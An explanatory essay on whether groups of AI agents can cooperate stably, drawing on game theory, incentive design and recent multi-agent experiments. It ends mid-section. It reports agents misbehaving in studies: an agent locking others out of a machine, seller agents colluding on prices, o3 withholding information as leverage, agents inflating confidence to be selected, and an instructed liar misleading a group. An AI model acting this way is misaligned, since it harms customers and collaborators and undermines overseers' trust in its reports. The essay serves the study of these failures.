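# Can distributed cognition among many AI agents be a stable cooperative equilibrium, and what would sustain it?

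## What would it mean for distributed cognition to be a stable cooperative equilibrium?

Distributed cognition is thinking done by a system of several agents and their shared records, where no single member holds the whole task. The agents can be people, as in a ship's crew, or computer programs. In recent AI systems they are often language-model agents, which are language models set up to pursue a goal over many steps using tools and messages. In game theory, a cooperative equilibrium is a state in which each agent does what serves the group because it could not do better for itself by acting differently. A group may think better than any of its members, yet cooperation can still break down if a member can gain by withholding a finding, lying about it, or letting the others do the work.

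### Navigation aboard a navy ship

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave the classic account of a group that thinks in this way in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). He observed navigation teams on the bridges of US Navy ships and treated the team, rather than any one sailor, as the thing that computes.

One person can usually navigate a ship on the open sea, but near a port the calculations may be too much for any individual, so a team takes over. On the ship Hutchins gives the pseudonym *Palau*, up to ten people fixed the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Charles Bazerman (1996) describes the cycle in *Review Symposium*, a set of separate reviews of Hutchins's book. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, together sight three landmarks and read the bearings off a scale. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.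 A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, while the navigator and an assistant supervise and interpret the charts and logs, but no one knows everything that is going on at any moment.

Two bearing lines would be enough to give a ship's position, and the third serves as a check. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins explain that the three lines form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes it bigger. They found surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they observed, yet the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. One reason is that sailors start by taking bearings and later move up to plotting them, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Sailors also overhear one another, and some ships appoint an evaluator who does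 none of the calculating and only watches for mistakes.

Bazerman thinks military discipline doesn't fully explain why each sailor does their part, since crews of merchant ships and yachts navigate in much the same way. Part of the explanation must be that the sailors are all aboard the same ship, so a lookout who shirks runs aground with everyone else. Software agents don't necessarily share a common fate, and the analogy with AI needs the most care on this point.

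### The counterpart among AI agents

*Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, applies Hutchins's framework to language models by locating an agent's competence partly outside the model, in memory stores, tools and the protocols that connect them. When several agents work together, they tend to split the task, search in parallel, pool what they find, and then decide.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment that follows this outline. Each of 45 agents had its own computer, access to a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each reported flaw was real and new. The forum roughly served as the ship's log, and the review as the third bearing. With the model Claude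 Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the benefit of teamwork, because about half of the group's finds lay outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and inside those directories the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group was at least looking in different places.

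Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents with complementary skills. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report, has a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to grow "like a city" rather than as one giant mind, with agents that copy themselves, divide up subtasks and recombine the results.

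Neither forecast shows whether the society would hold together. Tomašev and colleagues say it is an open problem which forms of organisation will arise, and Evans and colleagues call for agent institutions, modelled on courts and markets, that nobody has yet built at the scale they imagine. Some of the evidence Evans and colleagues give is also only weakly relevant. They point out that reasoning models trained only to get answers right begin to produce debates between different viewpoints in their reasoning, but those debates take place inside one model that receives one reward, so no participant can gain at another's expense.

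Separate agents may well gain from defecting, which means acting in a way that benefits the agent but harms the group more. When agents think together, one can defect by withholding a finding that others need, or by presenting a guess as a certainty so that the group adopts its answer. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that training which rewards agents for their judged share of the work invites free-riding (benefiting from what others produce without contributing) and deceptive claims of credit.

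An agent can also leave the thinking to its partners. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) documents a trained pair in which the reasoning agent often produced blank outputs, which shifted the burden to the planning agent and led the pair to wrong answers. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people social loafing. Models differ a good deal in how much they loaf. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), which simulated a group's presence without having agents exchange messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost accuracy steeply.

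Shared workspaces are another weak point. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system of limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run saw 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Messages can have the same effect as jobs, because reading all of them is expensive and, as *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) points out, requests left unread can hold up a whole network. (Hutchins had reached a related conclusion from computer simulations of communicating groups: more communication is not always better.)

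The crudest way to defect is to seize control. Anthropic gave three agents the same program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents mistook one another for saboteurs, and in many runs one agent ended the dispute by locking the others out of the machine.

### A game with three players

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The outcome may be one that none of them intended, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes. A game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, but all do worse if all defect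 than if all cooperate.

The public goods game is a simple social dilemma for any number of players. Each of n agents has one unit of effort and either contributes it to a common pool (x = 1) or keeps it (x = 0). The pool multiplies the contributions by a factor r and pays out equal shares to everybody, including those who gave nothing. Agent i therefore receives

1 − xᵢ + (r/n)·Σxⱼ

where the sum runs over all n agents, i included. For a group that thinks together, the unit might be the effort of checking a result and posting it where the others can use it.

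An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back r/n, its share of what its contribution produces. If r is less than n, the agent loses by contributing, whatever the others do. Each agent ends up with r if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. The group therefore gains from contributions when r is more than 1, and the game is a social dilemma when r is between 1 and n.

Take three agents and r = 1.5. Each contribution then pays 0.5 to every member.

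| How many of the other two contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 2 |

If all three agents contribute, they get 1.5 each. A lone defector gets 2 and leaves the two contributors with 1 each. If all defect, they get 1 each, and this is the only Nash equilibrium because an agent gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. The incentive to defect is stronger in larger groups. With a hundred agents and r still at 1.5, a contributor gets back only 0.015 of the unit it gave up. This holds for a single round, and agents that expect to meet again have different incentives.

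Some joint tasks, unlike a public goods game, give each agent a reason to contribute when all the others do, because success depends on the last contribution. *Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game* analyses players who each choose whether to help, at a cost c, with a joint effort that brings a benefit b if it succeeds. Universal cooperation is an equilibrium if the last helper raises the chance of success by at least c/b. Universal defection is an equilibrium if the first helper raises it by no more than c/b. Both conditions can hold at once. For example, if a report is worthless unless all three agents do their parts, each agent has a reason to work when the other two do, but no reason to start alone.

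### Common goals and conflicting goals

Some agents share a goal and only need to coordinate, while others have goals that partly conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification of failures on this difference. It calls a failure to cooperate "miscoordination" when the agents have the same goal and "conflict" when their goals differ.

The same models on the same task can cooperate or fail to, depending on how they are rewarded. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four small language models. Each member received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four in order. When the whole team shared one reward, it succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, the success rate was 13%. Under individual rewards, more and more agents learned to read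 their teammates' messages before sending their own number, and many ended up never sending it. Jha and colleagues liken this to a public goods game. The dilemma is if anything harsher than in the three-player version above, because sending its number does nothing to help an agent complete its own list. The shared reward removed the dilemma by rewarding every agent when any member of the team succeeded.

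In a second task, the agents explored a maze of rooms, and any of them could find the exit alone. The results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of reward. A teammate's report helped an agent earn its own reward in this task, so the agents' goals did not conflict. The experiments covered two tasks, with small models and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

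Agents that share a goal can still fail in many ways. In the maze, all agents saw the doors in the same order, and those that could not send messages tended to crowd into the same branch. Pooling information also gets harder as the group grows. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded with probability q, an agent that needs all the others' numbers collects them with probability q^(N−1), where N is the size of the group. At q = 0.9, that probability is 73% for four agents and 21% for sixteen, and the trained teams did struggle at sixteen.

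Telling agents to share a goal also does not guarantee that they act on it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed groups of ten agents to maximise the group's total revenue and made it free to send other agents the information they needed. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. By automating first the requests and then the replies, they traced most of the shortfall in both models to agents not sending what others had asked for. The agents gained nothing by this, so it was not defection in the strict sense, and a theory based only on incentives would not have predicted it.

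### Four meanings of "stable"

An arrangement can be stable in one respect and fragile in another. At a minimum, it must meet the Nash condition, which is that no single agent gains by deviating. Meeting this condition doesn't make an arrangement good, since universal defection in the public goods game meets it while universal contribution does not.

An arrangement may withstand a deviation by any single agent and still fail when two deviate together. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote which finding the group will act on, and all three vote honestly for the same one. A single agent that switches its vote changes nothing, but two that switch together decide the outcome. Joint deviations can also be beneficial. In the three-player game with r = 1.5, if two agents switch together from universal defection to cooperation, they receive 1 each, the same as before, but if all three switch,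 each receives 1.5. In coalition theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group of agents could improve on by acting on its own.

To be stable, cooperation would also have to survive errors and newcomers. The definition of a Nash equilibrium takes the other players' strategies as fixed and doesn't cover what happens after a mistake. The navigation teams that Seifert and Hutchins studied made frequent mistakes, and novices constantly replaced their experienced members, yet the teams kept producing good positions. If each agent in a group contributes only as long as all the others do, one lost message could end the cooperation.

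Finally, the agents have to find the arrangement. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, consider this the central difficulty and use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Most coordination problems have several equilibria, so a group is more likely to settle into a poor one than to find none, and a poor one may be difficult or impossible to leave. But groups sometimes reach a good equilibrium without a designer. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a ship that lost an important navigational instrument while entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new and stable division of labour, which arose partly from each sailor adjusting to immediate demands, before any of them understood it as a whole.

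These four conditions don't cover effects on people outside the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no channel still matched prices to the penny, using the public listings. Hammond and colleagues call such unwanted cooperation collusion, and an agreement of this kind could meet all four conditions at customers' expense.

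## Will agents share what they know and do their part of the thinking?

A group that thinks together needs each member to put in effort, which the others often can't see, and to report honestly what it finds. Economists worked on both problems long before language models existed, mostly with firms, juries and markets in mind.

### Dividing the output

Suppose ten agents research a question together and can observe only the finished report, not how much each agent worked on it. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that if a rule only divides the output among the members, the efficient level of effort is not an equilibrium.

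In a simple model, output is the sum of the agents' efforts, and the agents split it equally. An effort of e costs an agent e²/2. More effort benefits the group until its marginal cost, e, equals its marginal output, 1. Efficient effort is therefore 1, and ten agents produce 10 at a total cost of 5, for a surplus of 5. But each agent keeps only a tenth of what it adds, so it stops increasing its effort at e = 1/10. Output is then 1, total cost is 0.05 and the surplus is 0.95. For n agents, equilibrium effort is 1/n and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), which stays below 1 however many agents join.

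Unequal shares don't solve the problem. The simple argument is that an agent works efficiently only if it keeps all of each extra unit it produces, and a group can't give all of the same unit to every agent. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which shares change smoothly with output. It leaves out, for example, a rule that imposes a sudden fine when output falls short.

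A second argument covers fines as well. If all ten agents work at 1 and one cuts its effort to 0.99, it saves 0.00995 and output falls by 0.01. To deter this, the rule must take at least 0.00995 from that agent. Nobody can tell which agent it was, so the rule must take the same amount from all ten, or nearly 0.1 in total. Only 0.01 of output is missing, so the other 0.09 or so has to leave the group.

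Holmstrom's solution was to have an outsider run a scheme that doesn't return all the output to the members, which is already a richer contract than one that only divides output. If members dislike risk, however, the group can sometimes keep all its output and still get efficient effort. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed this with a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low.

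Developers who train AI agents can solve this problem more easily, because a training reward isn't money. They can credit each of the ten agents with the entire output, and each agent then chooses an effort of 1. With real payments, the developer would have to pay out ten times what the group produced. Jha and colleagues used this kind of shared training reward in their experiments.

### Auctioning the next step

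When agents share a reward, they can't tell from it whose effort helped. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *Economy of Minds* with a small market in which language-model agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. Each agent has a prompt, a condition that makes it eligible, and a bid. The highest eligible bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward the task then yields.

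Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and the right answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the solver, so it gains 3. The solver receives 6 from the checker, so it gains 1. The checker receives the 10, so it gains 4. An agent loses its bid if no other agent builds on its step and the step earns no reward. Between tasks, agents pay rent, bankrupt ones drop out, and the system adds altered copies of the rich ones.

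Holmstrom's result doesn't apply to this market, because the system can identify which agent took each step and pay for it separately. The market also doesn't test how selfish agents behave, since the system sets each agent's bid when it creates the agent and never changes it. Useful agents survive, but they can't bid strategically.

In *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B went from 15.9% to 57.0% correct on a set of mathematics problems after training in a market. That was the best run. The mean was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent that used the same model without the market agents' limits on output length. On financial research, the market's agents improved from 45% to 60%, while the single agent scored 45%. The societies had only 10 to 17 agents, and performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the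 market, such as the auction.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of agents running on a small Google model closed 82% of the accuracy gap between that model and a larger one, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost.

### Paying to find out

Finding things out also takes effort, and free sharing can remove the reason to do it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument about financial markets in 1980. If anyone could learn everything informed traders knew by looking at prices, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then contain no research findings. When information is costly, prices can therefore reveal only part of it, because informed traders must keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

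The same thing can happen in a group of agents. Say an agent must give up 2 units of value to find a fact worth 1 unit to each of ten agents, including itself. If it shares the fact with everyone, it loses 1 unit, so nobody looks, even though the group would gain 8. A group that pools everything its agents find has to reward discovery in some other way.

*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017 draft) treats effort and information together. It proposes a scheme in which some members receive shares of the output and pay bonuses to their peers in proportion to those shares. A member with 30% of the output also pays 30% of every bonus, so if it misleads a colleague about which work is worth doing, it bears 30% of the loss. The scheme achieves the best possible outcome when the private information is about how the work produces output, but this result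 doesn't extend to agents with private information about how burdensome they find their own effort.

### Voting on the evidence

Groups often pool what they know by voting. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why this can work. Suppose an odd number of voters each have the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With p = 0.6, three voters reach the right answer 65% of the time, eleven voters 75% and 101 voters 98%.

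Agents built on one model are probably not independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes, as Anthropic found in its experiments. The theorem also assumes that each voter votes as their own evidence suggests. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that this may not be an equilibrium, even when all voters want the right answer.

In a simple example, three agents check a program and vote on whether it has a flaw. Before they check, the chance of a flaw is 50%. If there is a flaw, each agent has a 60% chance of finding signs of it. If there is none, each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. An agent that finds nothing puts the chance of a flaw at about 30%, so its own evidence favours voting "sound".

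But its vote matters only if the other two disagree. If they vote on their evidence, a disagreement means that one of them found signs of a flaw and the other didn't. Finding signs is strong evidence of a flaw, and finding none is only weak evidence against one, so the chance of a flaw is 68% even if this agent found nothing either. Whenever its vote matters, the agent therefore does better by voting "flawed", whatever it found.

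If one agent reasons like this and always votes "flawed" while the other two vote on their evidence, accuracy under majority rule rises from 82% to 87%, though the group wastes one agent's check. If all three reason this way, they all vote "flawed" regardless of their evidence, and accuracy drops to 50%.

Letting a single vote declare the program flawed solves the problem. An agent's vote then matters only when neither of the others found anything, so the agent should vote on its own evidence. Honest voting becomes an equilibrium, and the group is right 90% of the time. The agents could also tell each other what they found before voting, which works as long as they want the same outcome. If their preferences conflict, they may lie in the discussion too.

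### Scoring a report against the truth

Agents can report how confident they are as well as vote. A scoring rule scores an agent on the probability it reported and what turned out to be true. The rule is strictly proper if an agent maximises its expected score only by reporting its real belief. An example is the Brier score, 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that believes a claim with probability 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6, and 0.67 if it reports 0.9. A report that differs from the agent's belief by d lowers its expected score by d².

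This works only if someone eventually learns the truth and the agent cares only about its score. The second condition fails when a coordinator uses the reports to decide which agents get attention. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent just below the cutoff gains a fixed benefit b by exaggerating enough to cross it. The agent loses only ηd², where d is the size of the exaggeration and η is the weight on the score. If η is 1, an agent that exaggerates by 0.05 loses 0.0025, so even a small benefit from selection outweighs the loss.

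They tested this by having six agents answer each of 200 web-search queries, with the system selecting the two that reported the highest confidence. Each agent first gave an answer and its confidence, then reported its confidence again under different rewards. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

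An older solution deducts the exact benefit of being selected from each agent's pay, then adds the score. Zhou and colleagues extended this by also charging a selected agent for the value it displaces and crediting it if its answer proves useful. In a second test, the agents had a tool that computed the expected payoff of every possible report but didn't point out the best one. With the Brier score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, perhaps because the tool made it obvious that exaggerating would raise their payoff. Deducting the benefit of selection cut this to 2.1%, and the extended scheme cut it to 0.8%. Because the agents had the tool, these figures don't show how well they would respond to either scheme without it.

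The designer also has to know how much being selected is worth to the agents. In a replay where a program chose the reports and this value was off by 5%, only 46.5% of the extended scheme's selections exactly matched those that honest reports would have produced, compared with about 15% for the simpler scheme.

Checking only some answers preserves the expected incentives if each check counts for proportionally more, but it makes payments less predictable. Checking one answer in ten raised the variance of payments to 15 to 30 times that of full checking. The incentive guarantees also don't cover agents that collude.

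### Scoring without the truth

Peer prediction is designed for questions whose answers nobody can check. It scores an agent by how well its answer helps predict someone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the method to language models. An "expert" model estimates the probability of agent B's answer, then estimates it again after seeing agent A's answer. Agent A's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. If A's answer raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, A scores 0.47. If A's answer is noise, A scores zero.

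Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this game, and no agent does better in any other equilibrium. The theorem requires all agents and experts to start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues proved that an approximate version still holds when beliefs differ, as long as the pools of agents and experts are large and varied enough.

Honesty is one equilibrium, but another is for every agent to give the same answer to every question. Nobody's answer then helps to predict anything, and an agent that starts answering honestly on its own still earns nothing. The method also rewards agents for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true, so agents that share a mistake aren't penalized for it.

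Results for peer prediction are encouraging so far. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining a deceptive 8-billion-parameter model on peer-prediction scores restored most of the truthfulness it had lost in earlier training, even though the expert model used to compute the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. By contrast, a language model acting as an ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when it faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

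### Wagers and markets

Agents can also stake something on their reports, which lets the group give more weight to those that expect to do well. In the standard wagering scheme, each agent states a probability and a stake, then wins or loses in proportion to how far its score is above or below the group's average. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this scheme. An agent's best stake is always either nothing or the maximum, so the group learns little from it about how much the agent knows. Honest reporting may also stop being the best strategy if agents would change their minds on seeing the others' reports.

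Their version pays an agent w(s − b) − cw², where w is its stake, s its score, b a benchmark that depends only on the other agents, and c a constant. The agent can't influence the benchmark, so it should report its real belief whatever the others do. Its best stake is the amount by which it expects to beat the benchmark, divided by 2c, and an agent that expects to score below the benchmark stakes nothing. The scheme still needs someone to reveal the truth later and someone to cover a possible loss, which the designer can cap. On question-answering and forecasting benchmarks, the scheme predicted about as well as methods that train the weights centrally.

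In a prediction market, agents trade a share that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) used an automated market maker that in effect pays each trader for improving the logarithmic score of the price. A trader that considers only the current round should therefore move the price to the probability it assigns to yes.

Three agents traded in turn in each of his markets, and three random yes-or-no signals determined the answer. In the easiest version, each agent saw one signal, and the answer was yes if at least two signals were yes. The first agent should move the price to 0.75 if its signal is yes and to 0.25 if it is no. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal from the price, and if both signals are yes, it can move the price to 1.

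In the hardest version, each agent saw the other two agents' signals but not its own, and the answer was yes only if exactly two signals were yes. All three were yes, so the first two agents should leave the price at 0.5, and the third must work out what they would have done if they had seen different signals.

Theory predicts success in every version. Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that such markets reveal the truth in every Nash equilibrium if the share is "separable", which roughly means that traders can't all be content with a price while the share's true value is still in doubt. Galanis's shares all met this condition.

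The agents nevertheless failed at the harder versions. In 1,772 markets run in January 2026 with eight models, the median price of the correct answer was close to 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These newer models did better in every version except the hardest, where 16.7% of markets ended close to the truth, compared with 18.7% before. They were confidently wrong less often (10.4% against 30.3%), but two thirds of their markets finished near 0.5.

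The agents held information back, but not very skilfully. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes. They tended to reveal more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even if they knew that the market would last nine rounds. The first two traders didn't reveal more on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Allowing public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy. Selfish but competent traders should have found the truth, so the agents failed because they reasoned poorly, and larger rewards for accuracy would probably not have fixed that.

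### Failures of incentive and failures of skill

It often takes an experiment to tell whether an agent won't share or can't. Yadav and colleagues separated the two in the experiment described earlier, in which agents gave up nothing by helping, by automating one side of the exchange at a time. Low output when requests are automated suggests that agents are unwilling to send information, while low output when replies are automated suggests that they lack skill in asking for it or in handing in finished work.

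They then tried two remedies separately. One was explicit instructions to request everything needed, send whatever others request and submit at once. The other was a bonus for each piece of information sent, worth 10% of a completed task. The table gives results for four of the eight models, all from 2025.

| Model | Output with automated requests (% of best possible) | Output with automated replies (% of best possible) | Change with instructions | Change with bonus |
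|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64.4% | +20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +5.9% | −4.7% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the best possible. o3's private notes often treated information as something to bargain with, and 39.3% of them contained explicit reasoning about withholding or leverage. Claude Sonnet 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes contained no such reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini struggled with the task itself, and instructions helped it more than the bonus did. Yadav and colleagues conclude that bonuses fix unwillingness and instructions fix incompetence, but GPT-5-mini doesn't quite fit this pattern. It performed almost perfectly when it didn't have to send anything, yet it gained more from instructions than from the bonus, so an instruction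 to send what others request can evidently change an agent's willingness too.

Anthropic's hidden-fact test gave the agents no reason to withhold anything. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual members held facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the better one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. For a group to succeed, a member has to recognise that its own fact is decisive, and the others have to believe it despite an apparent consensus.

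Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by trusting too much. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical in general would improve results here but worsen them in the hidden-fact test. Anthropic suggests that agents need something like courts or peer review, which make trust depend on the source and its interests.

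The damage can be greater when the liar takes part in the discussion. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents part of a story about an object moving from place to place. Together, the parts were enough to work out where the object ended up. When all the agents were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two agents that had seen the final move lied about it, the rate among the other four fell to 14.17%. By the last round, 70.7% of statements by the three agents that hadn't seen the final move agreed with the liar, and 25.4% agreed with the honest witness.

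The models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5) did little or no reasoning before they answered, so they might do better with more. Most of the harm came from the liar's initial testimony rather than from anything it said later. In a variant with GPT-5.5, the liar testified and then left before the discussion. The group found the truth 47 percentage points less often than when the same agent left without testifying, so the honest agents had enough evidence but the lie misled them.

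A larger reward for accuracy wouldn't have stopped this lying agent, because it was following an instruction to deceive and wasn't trying to score well. The agents that hear its claims have to guard against them. Adding three observers with no evidence of their own cut the number of majorities for the false answer by 90%, but it didn't produce more correct majorities, because the observers also doubted the honest witness. Yan and colleagues recommend that systems track where each claim originated, so that four agents repeating one report count as one witness.

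## Can repeated dealings keep a large group cooperating?

In a single round of the public goods game, every agent does better by defecting. Agents that expect to meet again also have to consider that the others can respond to a defection by withholding their own contributions later. Whether this threat is enough to keep them cooperating depends partly on how likely they are to meet again and, in a large group, even more on what they can see of one another.

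### The folk theorem

Suppose that after each round, the same agents play another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. Each agent uses a strategy called grim trigger, in which it contributes until somebody defects and then never contributes again.

With n agents and a multiplier of r, an agent that defects while the others contribute gains 1 − r/n in that round, which is the unit it keeps minus its share of what the unit would have produced. From the next round on, everyone defects, so it receives 1 per round instead of r. It therefore loses r − 1 in each later round, and it can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. Contributing is at least as good as defecting if

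1 − r/n ≤ (r − 1)·δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

The threat is credible, because once all the others have stopped contributing, an agent can't do better than to stop too.

If r is again 1.5, three agents need a δ of at least 0.5, which means that they expect one more round on average. With a hundred agents, the threshold is about 0.66, or about two more rounds on average. As the group grows, the threshold approaches 1/r, here about 0.67, but never exceeds it. Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), makes the more general point that if everyone sees every past action, there is no obvious reason why larger groups should find it harder to cooperate.

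The argument fails if the agents know which round is the last. No agent has a reason to contribute in that round, so agents in the round before it have no future cooperation to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The folk theorem extends this result to other games and other outcomes. If agents care enough about the future and see everything that happens, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the others could jointly force on it. In the public goods game that payoff is 1, since an agent can always keep its own unit.

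The theorem therefore permits cooperation without predicting it. Three patient agents with r = 1.5 might contribute in every round and get 1.5 each. They might also let one agent skip every other round. That agent then averages 1.75 and the other two average 1.25, still more than the 1 they would each get if cooperation ended. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, however likely the agents are to meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that an agent in a repeated game still has to work out which of the many equilibria to play, and how a population settles on one depends on learning and selection.

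### Mistakes in a large group

Grim trigger works only if no agent ever fails to contribute, even by accident. Suppose each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, perhaps because a tool crashes or a message goes missing. Three agents get through a round without a mistake 97% of the time, and their first mistake comes after about 34 rounds on average. A hundred agents get through a round without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100), and their chance of doing so five times in a row is below 1%.

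The hundred agents could be more forgiving, for example by overlooking up to three missing contributions in a round and ending cooperation for good only if there are four or more. Accidents alone would then end cooperation in 1.8% of rounds. But an agent's deliberate defection would trigger the end of cooperation only if exactly three others slipped in the same round, which has a 6% chance. With r = 1.5, the continuation probability needed to deter defection rises from 0.66 to almost 0.99, or from about two expected further rounds to more than eighty. If the agents expect fewer rounds than that, each does better by defecting and passing it off as an accident.

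Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this problem is general. If actions are subject to error and every punishment falls on the whole group, the patience needed for cooperation grows almost exponentially with group size. Cooperation requires much less patience when consequences fall on individuals, but the group then needs enough information about each member. A single measure of the group's output, such as the quality of a finished report, reveals less about each member as the group grows.

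Spot checks can identify defectors. If a system checks five of its hundred agents at random in each round, a defector has a 5% chance of being caught, so deterring it requires a penalty of at least 20 times what it gains by defecting. Someone also has to impose that penalty, and doing so may leave the punisher worse off.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found a similar tension in 1988, when they modelled how reciprocity might evolve in groups. In their model, agents join groups at random, and reciprocators keep contributing as long as enough of the others contributed in the previous round. If reciprocators require everyone else to contribute, reciprocity seldom gets started in a large group. Even when 95% of a population are reciprocators, the chance that one of them joins a group with 99 other reciprocators is 0.6%. If they tolerate some defectors, the defectors can benefit from the reciprocators'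 contributions without making any themselves.

Boyd and Richerson concluded that reciprocity is unlikely to explain cooperation in large groups. In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa considers that conclusion premature because it assumes all-or-nothing responses. In his model, agents vary their contributions on a continuous scale according to the average contribution of the others, which significantly changes the results.

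### Enforcement among strangers

In a large network, agents may change partners constantly and see only their own dealings. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that cooperation is possible even then. In its model, agents pair off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. *Lecture 16*, a set of course slides (Pei, 2023), gives each agent a payoff of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l. Agents don't know who their partner is or what happens in the other pairs.

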